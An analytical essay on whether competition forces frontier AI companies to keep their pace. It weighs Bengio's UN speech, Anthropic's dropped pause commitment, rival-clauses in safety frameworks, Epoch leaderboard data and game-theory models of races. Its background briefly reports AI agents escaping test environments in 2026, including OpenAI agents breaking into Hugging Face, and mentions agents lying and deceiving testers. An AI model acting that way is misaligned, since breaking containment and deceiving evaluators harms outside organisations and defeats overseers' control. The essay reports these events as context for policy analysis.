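# Does competition force the pace of AI deployment? Yoshua Bengio's claim that the race is not a law of nature

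## What did Bengio claim, and what would it mean for a race to force the pace?

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their chief executives say that such models could do catastrophic harm, and that they would slow down if their competitors did, but that no company can slow down alone. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked governments to reject that defence. He said that the race between the companies "is not a law of nature" but a result of their own choices. Whether he is right depends on what companies have done when they had reason to slow down. It also depends on what it would mean for competition to force a company's pace, which Bengio does not define in the speech.

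Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind present-day AI models. He founded the research institute Mila and, in 2025, LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI systems controllable by design. He also co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI with the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, as the Italian news agency Adnkronos reported in *L’AI irrompe al Consiglio di sicurezza* (2026). CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), calls him the most cited scientist alive. His standing lends weight to what he says about AI models, but rather less to a claim about how companies behave under competition, which he has to support with arguments as anyone else would.

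Bengio had in mind the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, which is led by Sam Altman and makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which is led by Dario Amodei and makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which is led by Demis Hassabis and makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them.

A company can speed up or slow down at several stages of a model's life. The first stage, pre-training, usually costs the most. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that the model learns in this stage to imitate a very large body of human writing, along with images and video. Developers then train the model further through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which they reward correct answers, finished tasks and conduct that human raters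 approve of. The next stage is deployment, the use of the trained model. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, often to build its successor. Amodei told the Security Council that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *AI giants warn of "existential dangers"* (2026). In a release, customers get the model too.

A company's pace is how fast it trains, uses internally and releases more capable models, and these speeds can differ. A developer may postpone a release for months while its engineers use the model every day. The difference matters more as the field approaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

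In mid-2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, escaped several times from the closed environments in which OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them and reached the systems of outside organisations. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. That September, France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened a meeting on the danger of humans losing control of advanced AI, and Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the Council, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Indian Express, and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Bengio as a speaker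 for September 2025, but the 2026 meeting was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Because the July break-in began in an internal evaluation, a later release date would not by itself have prevented it, so anyone who claims that a company "can slow down" needs to specify the stage.

### The speech, claim by claim

The passage on the race takes up only a few lines. Laid out as an argument, it goes like this:

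1. The companies say that they are trapped in a race.
2. The race is the product of choices that the companies themselves make.
3. Everyone loses the race.
4. The companies say that they would slow down if they could, and they can.
5. Nobody should count on their doing so.
6. Therefore governments should license frontier AI, require liability insurance and conclude international agreements.

Bengio names no company that says it is trapped, and he quotes no one. Amodei used the word in a January 2026 essay, but the sentence, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is about "human civilization" finding it hard to restrain such a lucrative technology. Another passage does describe a race, but between countries, whereas Bengio was talking about companies. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with democracies' need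 to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

In the remarks that the press reported, neither chief executive told the Council that his company was unable to slow down. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down enough to make sure that each technology it releases is safe, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* (2026). Altman told the ambassadors that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable and that OpenAI will slow down, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Amodei added that managing the risks is "bigger than any one company", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* (2026). Bengio therefore attacked a much starker position than the one he heard that day, although the companies have made a fuller case elsewhere, citing money, staff and less careful rivals.

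It is hard to deny that the race is a product of choices. People founded these companies, raised the capital and set the release dates. But it does not follow that any one of them can stop the race, or leave it without losing much. A bank run is also a product of choices, yet a depositor who sees the queue forming has a good reason to join it. Bengio had made a parallel claim twelve days before the speech, when he wrote that the agents' misbehaviour comes from the path the companies choose and "is not inevitable". The inference from choice to avoidability is much safer there, because a single developer can change how it trains its own models, whereas a race also depends on what its competitors do.

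Bengio's claim that everyone loses is a forecast about how the race ends. The companies set their pace by their own expectations, which may be different. In 2023, Bengio himself described their bet as building machines that are safe and very powerful and that help make everybody better off. He called this a reasonable plan if both the technical and the social problem could be solved. A company that thinks it will probably win, and probably without disaster, has less reason to want a shared slowdown than Bengio's claim implies.

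Bengio then says "They can" but gives no argument for it. There was some evidence for it at the same meeting, where Altman told the Council that OpenAI had earlier slowed development on its own over safety concerns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Altman has an interest in the matter, and the newspaper gives neither the length of the slowdown nor its cost. Still, if his statement is true, companies are not completely unable to slow down.

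Companies can't be counted on to slow down on their own, for one of two reasons. They might be able to slow down but not want to, or they might want to but face too much pressure from rivals. Either reason would justify a rule, but the rule would work differently. If a company is unwilling, licences and insurance have to change what is profitable. If it is willing but under pressure, a rule that also binds its rivals removes the pressure, and the company should welcome it.

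The last step also has a support unrelated to the race. Bengio complains that a small group in a handful of countries decides about a technology that affects everyone, and says that such decisions "should be made by us all". Altman conceded much of this when he said that the most important decisions cannot be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". This is a reason for governments to license frontier AI even if every company were ready to slow down. If no company could slow down alone, the case for a law would be stronger still, since nothing else would work. So Bengio's policy depends very little on the claim that the companies can slow down. That claim matters for whether they are to blame, and for what one may demand of them while there is no law.

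The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 noted in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* (2026).

### The October essay and the earlier remarks

Bengio returned to the subject on 8 October in an open letter to researchers, *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), which the news site Transformer published. He grants, as he had not in the speech, that the chief executives "face real constraints from shareholders, from profit incentives", and from the race they believe they are in. He then reports two arguments for speed. One is that China must not reach recursive self-improvement before the United States. The other is that each American company thinks it must get there first, because only it would deploy such a system morally. "I reject these arguments", he writes, arguing that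 neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

That reason bears on whether winning the race would be worthwhile. If nobody can yet build the AI safely, building it first has no merit, and the companies lose their best justification for hurrying. But this doesn't change the constraints they face. Shareholders may still lose patience with a company that slows down, whether or not its chief executive had a good reason to hurry.

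Bengio also says that the heads of the big laboratories do not act like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice", and he quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among staff who accept the race as a fact. If he is right, the race consists partly of people's expectations about one another, which can change faster than a market can. Altman's sentence to the Council, "We have a choice in front of us", is weaker evidence than Bengio suggests. He treats it as an admission that OpenAI chooses its pace, but in the longer quotation that Yeni Şafak prints, the choice is between AI as a renaissance and AI as an upheaval. Altman was speaking about where the technology leads, and did not say there whether OpenAI could slow down alone.

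Bengio no longer expects enough regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it, so he asks their employees who put safety first to leave. He has a stake in this because LawZero needs staff, as he says openly, and he reports that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero shows that AI researchers can work outside the race, but it is not a frontier developer with customers and shareholders to lose, so it is not an example of a developer that slowed down and kept its place. His historical parallel is also awkward for him. He writes that the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic weapons failed through "a race that neither side would step out of first", and AI companies describe their own situation in much the same way.

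Bengio had explained the pressure three years earlier, about as well as any company has. In an interview from the autumn of 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future"*, he described "a dangerous race between companies". He thought the leaders of many frontier laboratories were quite conscious of the risks, but newcomers with fewer scruples could cut corners on safety and human rights, and "they would win the market", because a company that ignores its effects on society has lower costs. He described these effects as externalities, the economists' term for costs that a business imposes on others and does not pay itself. A company that makes its product safe pays for that alone, even though everyone bears the harm if it doesn't. He said that safety makes up something like 97% of the cost of designing a drug, but gave no source. He concluded that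 the arrangement is "not sustainable" and saw two ways out, either rules that bind every company or laboratories that work for the public, on the model of CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

In the same interview, Bengio said it was a "false argument" to oppose rules at home because other countries, such as China, may ignore them, though he allowed that the geopolitical challenge may be among the hardest. His position changed mostly in emphasis between 2023 and 2026. In both the interview and the speech, he concluded that the state has to step in. His reason in the interview was that careful companies lose out in the market, while in the speech it was that companies could slow down but will not reliably do so. These views are consistent only if we are careful about what it means to say that companies "can" slow down.

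### Four senses of "forced"

When a company says that competition forces its pace, it may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The claim that competition forces the pace may mean that companies cannot act otherwise. Bengio's phrase about a law of nature denies that companies lack alternatives in the way a falling stone does. In this sense the claim is false, because one deliberate delay refutes it, and Altman says that OpenAI has made one. But hardly anyone claims that companies have no alternative, so Bengio gains little by refuting it.

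In a more serious sense, competition forces the pace if a company that slowed down would drop out of the frontier, because customers, investors and researchers would go to whoever had the better model. This is a factual claim, and how far it holds depends on the delay and the company. A year's delay is riskier than a fortnight's, a halt to pre-training is riskier than a late release, and a company with a long lead can delay longer than one that is barely keeping up. A company that has left the frontier may also go on selling good older models for years. Bengio could reply that staying at the frontier is itself a choice.

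The third meaning is that speed is each company's best reply to what the others do. "Best reply" is a term from game theory, and it means the action that serves a player best given the actions of the rest. Take two companies, A and B, and some invented numbers, where higher is better and A's result comes first:

| | B slows down | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

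A does better by going fast whether B slows down (4 against 3) or goes fast (1 against 0). The same holds for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. The race consists entirely of the two companies' choices, not a law of nature, and both lose by it. Yet neither gains by slowing down alone. Bengio's second and third claims are therefore true in this example, and so is the companies' complaint.

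Suppose instead that a company which races ahead of a slower rival gets only 2, perhaps because it fears an accident with a model it built in haste. Going fast is still the best reply to a fast rival, but slowing down is now the best reply to a slow one. Each company does whatever it expects the other to do, so two companies can race simply because each believes the other will. This version fits the October essay, which describes executives who "believe" themselves to be in a race. The two versions call for different remedies. Under the altered numbers, both companies would want to keep a conditional pledge, which is a promise to slow down if named others do so too. Under the original numbers, each would gain by breaking it, so an agreement would need a penalty and verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping to the agreed limit.

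The numbers stand for whatever a company cares about, so they can include the risk of a catastrophe for humanity, which the chief executives say the technology could cause. If they give that risk enough weight, slowing down may be their best reply even to a fast rival, unless they also think that the rival would cause the catastrophe anyway, or that their own presence at the frontier makes it less likely. Their case for speed rests on those beliefs as much as on commercial competition.

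Lastly, calling speed "forced" may be a way to excuse it morally, as people sometimes excuse a wrong done under threat. The excuse is stronger when the threat is grave, when the person did not help create it, and when the harm done is not out of all proportion to the harm avoided. A frontier developer does poorly on each count if it fears losing market share, if it helped start the race, and if the risk falls on people who never agreed to bear it. Bengio's charge that companies and countries take "reckless risks" concerns this moral question. So does his remark in Obsolete's interview that fossil fuel companies had very strong incentives to lie about pollution, which he plainly meant to explain their conduct, not excuse it. Speed can be a company's best reply to its rivals and still be wrong. The companies often argue that speed is right because a worse developer would otherwise lead, which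 is a claim that speed is justified and therefore needs no excuse.

### Each company alone, or all of them together

"They can" is ambiguous because its subject is plural. "The guests can lift the piano" may be true of the guests together but false of each guest alone. Bengio could mean that each company could slow down without any assurance that its rivals will do the same, which is unilateral restraint. He could also mean that the companies could slow down together, by agreement, law or treaty, which is coordinated restraint. Competitive pressure is the loss of revenue, capital, staff or influence that a company expects if it slows down and its rivals do not. It weighs only against unilateral restraint, because if every company slows down, there is no faster rival to lose to.

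The context of the remark suggests Bengio meant that each company could slow down on its own. He was contradicting the companies, which do not deny that they could all slow down together and are asking to do so. In June 2026 the Miami Herald reported that Anthropic wanted a system in which governments and developers decide collectively when to slow work on the technology. If Bengio meant only that the companies could slow down together, he agreed with Anthropic and had no reason to present his view as a disagreement.

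His other statements favour the collective reading. A race in which everyone loses is a textbook example of a problem that the parties have to solve jointly, and the speech goes on to say that "we must agree collectively" that no company and no country should build a system capable of large-scale harm. In 2023 he had said explicitly that the careful company loses the market. His remedies fit either reading, since licensing suits a company that will not slow down as well as one that cannot. He probably meant something in between, that each company has more room to slow down than it admits and that all of them together have plenty. A company can also bring coordination nearer on its own by offering a conditional pledge, opening itself to inspection, or supporting a law that would bind it. A developer that blames the race for its pace has a weaker justification if it has done none of these things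 than if it has tried them all.

The best evidence that a company can slow down alone would be a developer that held back training, internal use or release at a real sacrifice while its rivals went on, and a year later still had its customers, investors, researchers and a model at the frontier. Short delays prove less, and a delay caused by a technical fault or a shortage of computing power proves nothing, because the company was not giving anything up. Amodei's pledge to the Council is a promise about the future, and as reported it covers releases. The evidence against would be a company that held back and lost its place for that reason, or that dropped its restraint when a rival moved. Even then, one would have to ask whether the company had to respond or merely preferred to. A release brought forward by a week to spoil a competitor's announcement shows that rivals affect the timing, but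 hardly that the company's survival was at stake.

The collective reading would gain support if competitors could lawfully agree on restraint, if each could check what the others do inside their own data centres, and if the agreement could reach Chinese developers and the unscrupulous newcomers who worried Bengio in 2023. Altman appealed to precedent, telling the Council that competing countries have sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* (2026). The reading would lose support if cheating were easy and hard to detect, or if a single developer outside the agreement could quickly catch up with those inside. At the same meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios delivered the American refusal, speaking against "a global regulatory scheme". That refusal makes coordinated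 restraint less likely but does not show that it is impossible, just as a company's refusal would not.

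## Why do the companies say that none of them can slow down alone?

Anthropic published the fullest version of the companies' case on the day it withdrew a promise to slow down. The promise was part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before Anthropic trains it further or releases it. From September 2023, the policy required Anthropic to pause training or delay release if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help people make biological weapons, and the matching safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic confirmed that it would no longer keep "its commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", Firstpost reported.

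In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change in its rules to "a collective action problem". It argues that one developer's caution may achieve little because the danger to the public depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its rules in anticipation of the problem.

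In the announcement that went with the policy, Anthropic (2026) instead emphasises three difficulties. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, let alone persuade others that it had. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND judges "currently not possible". None of these difficulties comes from a rival's better product, and a company with no competitors would still face the ambiguous tests and unattainable security. Anthropic gave competition more prominence when it spoke to journalists. In a statement in Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" along with weak regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that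 unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic also reports that it met the previous tier of safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Filtering out dangerous questions and answers is a different burden from waiting for months, so this is little evidence of how a pause would affect the company. But by the company's own account, some unilateral restraint was manageable.

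The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Others were more concerned about the lost promise to pause. A participant in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said that the policy tied the company to the mast, as the sailors tied Ulysses before they passed the Sirens. Such a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, but Anthropic rewrote it before reaching the levels at which that might have happened, so nobody found out how much a pause under the old rules would have hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz records a further worry: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" If other companies reason that way, Anthropic's withdrawal helps to cause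 the careless competition it gave as a reason for withdrawing.

### The argument from necessity

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, added in September that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and that developers who slowed down together could do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Taken together with the February policy, his reasoning gives an argument of this form:

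1. Rivals are close, so a developer that slows down alone soon loses its place at the frontier.
2. With its place it loses customers, capital and staff, and since AI now helps to build AI, it may never catch up.
3. Away from the frontier it can no longer do the most useful safety research, or influence other companies and governments.
4. The developers that move ahead of it are less careful.
5. So slowing down alone costs the company dearly and leaves the world no safer, perhaps less safe.
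6. If all developers slowed down together, none would lose its place.
7. Therefore a careful developer should keep up with its rivals and press for limits that bind them all.

The conclusion is about what a careful developer *should* do, which is a weaker claim than that no developer *can* slow down. Anthropic's own wording is weaker too. The company wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations for the industry unilaterally, but a company can act without having promised to, and Anthropic later did. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post in which Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend).

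Amodei's view of what is possible changed during 2026. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as affirming a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was writing that developers "must slow the pace", and he proposed outside evaluators, coordination among democracies and talks with China.

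In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. This fits premise 4, because a careful leader doesn't help if nobody can build the technology safely, as Bengio's October essay implies. It fits premise 2 badly, because customers, investors and staff could still leave if Anthropic stopped. Amodei must therefore think that Anthropic could stop despite that pressure, so his case depends mainly on who would lead instead.

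### Clauses about rivals in the safety frameworks

Other developers' safety rules already took rivals' actions into account before Anthropic dropped its pledge. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It undertakes to confirm first that the risks have actually changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind says less specifically, in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

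Anthropic's clauses about competitors mostly add commitments rather than relax them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has an appendix of commitments that apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are keeping to the same standard. The heading "Commitments Related to Competitors" is still in the contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July. GovAI notes that Anthropic also promises to match a competitor's safeguards where they work better and cost about the same.

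If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, a single careless release could lead all the others to loosen their rules, and each could truthfully say that somebody else had moved first. OpenAI's conditions guard against this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Looser rules speed up a release only if the safeguards were what held the model back, so such clauses are weaker evidence about pace than they first seem. They do show that the companies foresaw the pressure and planned to give way to some of it.

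### How a slower company would lose ground

The most obvious pressure comes from customers. Many businesses connect their own software to a model on the developer's servers. When a rival releases a new model, they can send it the same requests and switch if its answers are better. The slower company then earns less, can afford less computing power and trains a weaker successor, which loses it more customers. Contracts, security checks and habit slow this switching. Because customers can compare only models that are on sale, they react to a late release at once but don't notice a pause in pre-training until it delays a product.

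Musk distinguished research from release when he said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies that did this would give up sales while continuing their research, whereas a pause in pre-training would, in the short run, hold back research and leave sales largely intact. Amodei believes that careful practices can also win customers. Comparing that gain with the sales lost to delay would require an estimate of how many customers leave for each week of delay, which people who argue that companies can't slow down alone usually don't provide.

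Investors create a different kind of pressure. A developer must reserve chips and data-centre capacity long before it knows what its next model will earn. It must pay for them even if the model is late, using revenue or new capital from investors who expect growth. A delay threatens both sources of money, so a company that has committed to moving fast finds it harder to slow down later. The damage is limited, because the company can often use chips reserved for training to serve paying customers or run safety tests in the meantime. The company also chose the size of its commitments, so it can hardly blame its rivals for the bills.

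Anthropic and OpenAI could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars by listing their shares, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion, and he describes an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Altman, however, postponed OpenAI's listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do in 2026 and would do it better in private hands (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If that was his reason, the delay confirms that shareholders can push a company to hurry, but it also shows that managers have some control over that pressure.

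Staff are the third channel. Researchers want the best models and plenty of computing power, and many hold shares whose value depends on growth. If they think their employer is falling behind, they can join a rival and take what they know with them. But Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. His account covers only people who chose Anthropic, and those who went elsewhere might give different reasons, but it suggests that caution can also attract talent.

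The best-known departure of 2026 is also evidence against the argument that staff would leave a slowing company for a faster rival. Jacob Coxon did not leave Anthropic for one. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) describes an unnamed man who seems to be Coxon. The man had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he quit the industry saying that the people who build these systems privately believe the systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The fatalism that Coxon described, in the phrase that Bengio quoted, belongs to those who stayed. They may do little to press their managers for a slowdown, even while they fear the result, but that does not mean they would leave if one came. This is one man's impression of his colleagues, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample, so it is better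 evidence of a mood than of how many people share it.

The fourth and newest channel is internal use. Engineers who use the current model to help build the next one finish sooner, and the new model speeds them up again. If one company is six weeks ahead of another and both work at the same speed, the gap is still six weeks a year later. But if the leader's better model lets it work 10% faster, it does about 57 weeks' worth of its rival's work in 52 weeks, and the gap grows to roughly eleven weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short delay might matter for a long time. A later release date would not reduce this pressure, because the company could still use the model internally.

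Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. That supports the first half of the mechanism. The second half, that being ahead helps a company get further ahead, holds only if the leader gains more than its competitors, who have strong models of their own and can learn from what the leader releases.

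### A six-week delay in numbers

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score, its Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026, first place on the index changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. This strongly supports the first premise. Rivals are close, and a company that waits may well lose first place within two months.

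The same figures are evidence against the second premise. Companies that had fallen behind kept overtaking the leader, which could hardly have happened so often if losing the lead meant losing customers, capital and staff for good. Being ahead also did not help companies much to pull further ahead, or leads would have grown longer until nobody could catch the leader. Amodei could answer that the acceleration he describes began "roughly this summer", which a record ending in June barely covers. He may be right, but the claim that a slower company could never catch up is then a prediction that the previous two years of data do not support.

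The index also gives a rough price for a delay as long as the one Anthropic announced. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, so a delay of that length costs:

- 14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points at the slower rate;
- 15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points at the faster one.

Whether a company loses first place through such a delay depends on its lead when the delay begins. If the rival improved at the usual rate and the leader not at all, a leader that started three points ahead would finish about 1.3 points ahead, and one that started one point ahead would finish about 0.7 points behind. The comparison is rough in other ways too. New models arrive in jumps, so a company can wait six weeks and keep its whole lead because no rival released anything, or it can lose first place in a day. A delay in pre-training affects the score only months later, and by then the company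 may have made up part of it with more computing power.

A company that delayed for a year, however, would lose the full 14 or 15 points, about nine times as much. We can't tell from leads of seven weeks whether it could recover from that.

The index measures how well a model does on a set of tests, not how much revenue it earns. Customers also consider speed, price, reliability and whether a product fits their existing software, and some may not notice a difference of 1.7 points on the tasks they care about. Others, whose work is just beyond what the older model can do, may switch for a smaller difference. Estimating the effect on revenue would require data on how sales respond to changes in rank, which the index does not contain. The first premise is therefore based on measurement, while the commercial loss in the second is plausible but of unknown size.

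### Who would lead instead?

The replacement argument, premises 3 to 5, does not depend on slowing down hurting the company. A careful company could slow down and stay rich, but someone else would then have the most capable model. If that developer took fewer precautions, the careful company's restraint may have made a catastrophe more likely. This worry predates the present race. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* sets out several objections to slowing AI before questioning them. One, drawn from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, is the fear that criticism would discourage the friendliest companies and "the reckless ones will get there first".

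Premise 3 is the weakest of these. Amodei himself notes that what he calls the race to the top, in which companies copy one another's good practices, "still works to some extent" for a company that is not in the lead. Safety research probably varies in how much it needs the very best model. Studying how a new model deceives its testers requires that model, but many other questions can be studied with an earlier one, and on Epoch's record the previous leader is often only weeks behind. Anthropic's fear that responsible developers would *lose* their ability to do safety research describes a company that has dropped out of the race, which is a much worse position than second place.

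As for premise 4, a commenter in the forum thread *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost* observes that Anthropic's leaders need only assume that they have better alignment techniques, and care more about alignment, than their competitors. Any other company's leaders can assume the same. Suppose four companies each believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if they lead and 20% if any other company does. Each concludes that dropping back would double the danger, so all four race. At most one of them can be more careful than all the rest, so at least three are mistaken about themselves or their rivals, even though they have the same reasons for racing as a company that is right.

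The argument could still hold for the company that really is the most careful. But that company's belief in its own care is poor evidence, since the others believe the same of themselves, and outsiders need something better, such as incident records or inspectors' findings. The belief became harder to hold in September, when Berkowitz reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace within hours. A chief executive who still says his rivals are too reckless to be trusted with the lead has to explain why their stated worries are less sincere than his.

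Even if a company is right that it is more careful than its rivals, the argument has two further gaps. First, it sets no limit on the risk the company may take. With the numbers above, a company that let its own figure rise from 10% to 19% to keep up could still say that it was safer than the alternative. By this reasoning, the least careful rival would set the pace for the careful company too. Second, the argument treats the rivals' speed as fixed, although Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose that rivals would hurry less without the careful company in front, so that the risk with one of them in the lead fell from 20% to 8%. The careful company would then make the world safer by dropping back, even though it is the best of the four. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but a company that relies on the replacement argument has to assume that it is small.

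The argument that a company cannot slow down alone is strongest when the company can prove it is more careful than its rival, the rival would go just as fast without competition from it, and the delay would be longer than the company's lead. The argument is much weaker for a delay of a few weeks among companies whose chief executives say they have the same fears.

### The race as a story for investors

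Some critics think that the companies talk about a race because it benefits them. When Amodei wrote in January that the trillions of dollars at stake were a trap, Quartz wrote that his essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Telling investors that the winner will take an enormous market, and that the contest will be decided soon, gives them a reason to invest now. It also gives the public a reason to excuse the companies' speed. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, questions the remedy, since rules that slow everyone would protect large developers from newcomers. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage.

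None of this refutes the argument, because a claim can be both profitable and true. Goertzel's more charitable reading is that sincere worry and self-interest are so mixed that people explain their motives in whatever way supports their self-image. On either reading, the premises that rest mainly on the companies' word deserve less trust than those that others have measured. But a claim made to raise money can also become true. Once investors have funded a race and a company has spent their money on data centres, it has bills that it can pay only by growing, so its next claim that it cannot afford to slow down will be more accurate than its first.

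## What do mathematical models of races predict?

Part of the companies' case is that a developer loses by slowing down alone, even though all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built models to find out when claims like this are true. A model specifies the players, what each can do and how much each outcome is worth to them. The modeller then works out the equilibria, which are the combinations of choices where no player gains by changing only its own choice. Depending on the payoffs, a race may be the only equilibrium, a shared slowdown may be the only one, or both may be possible.

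### Two companies and two games

Suppose that companies A and B compete for a market worth 10. At equal speed they get 5 each. If only one goes fast, it gets 9 and leaves the other 1. Speed also brings a risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing: 10% if one company goes fast and 20% if both do. Each expected payoff is the company's share of the market times the chance that no disaster happens. With A's payoff first, this gives:

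| | B slows down | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 5, 5 | 0.9, 8.1 |
| A goes fast | 8.1, 0.9 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Going fast gains A 3.1 either way (8.1 instead of 5, or 4 instead of 0.9), so A would go fast even if it completely trusted B to go slowly. A promise to go slowly therefore needs to be enforced with an expected penalty of more than 3.1 for breaking it. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 6.2.

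Now leave the market as it is and raise the risk of disaster to 50% if one company goes fast and 60% if both do:

| | B slows down | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 5, 5 | 0.5, 4.5 |
| A goes fast | 4.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Each company does best by matching the other. If the other slows down, slowing down is worth 5 and going fast is worth 4.5. If the other goes fast, slowing down is worth 0.5 and going fast is worth 2. A conditional pledge would therefore hold without penalties, as long as each company was confident enough that the other would slow down. If A thinks that B will slow down with probability x, slowing down is worth 0.5 + 4.5x to A and going fast is worth 2 + 2.5x, so A does better by slowing down if x is above 75%.

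The two games differ only in the risk. With these market shares, a company no longer wants to race ahead of a slow rival if racing alone creates a risk above 4/9 (about 44%). So two people can agree that AI companies are in a race but disagree about whether a promise would end it, because one thinks disaster is more likely.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, are playing the stag hunt. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its builders would be most likely to lose control of it. The argument applies only partly to companies, because a company can make a great deal of money from a model that gives nobody a decisive advantage.

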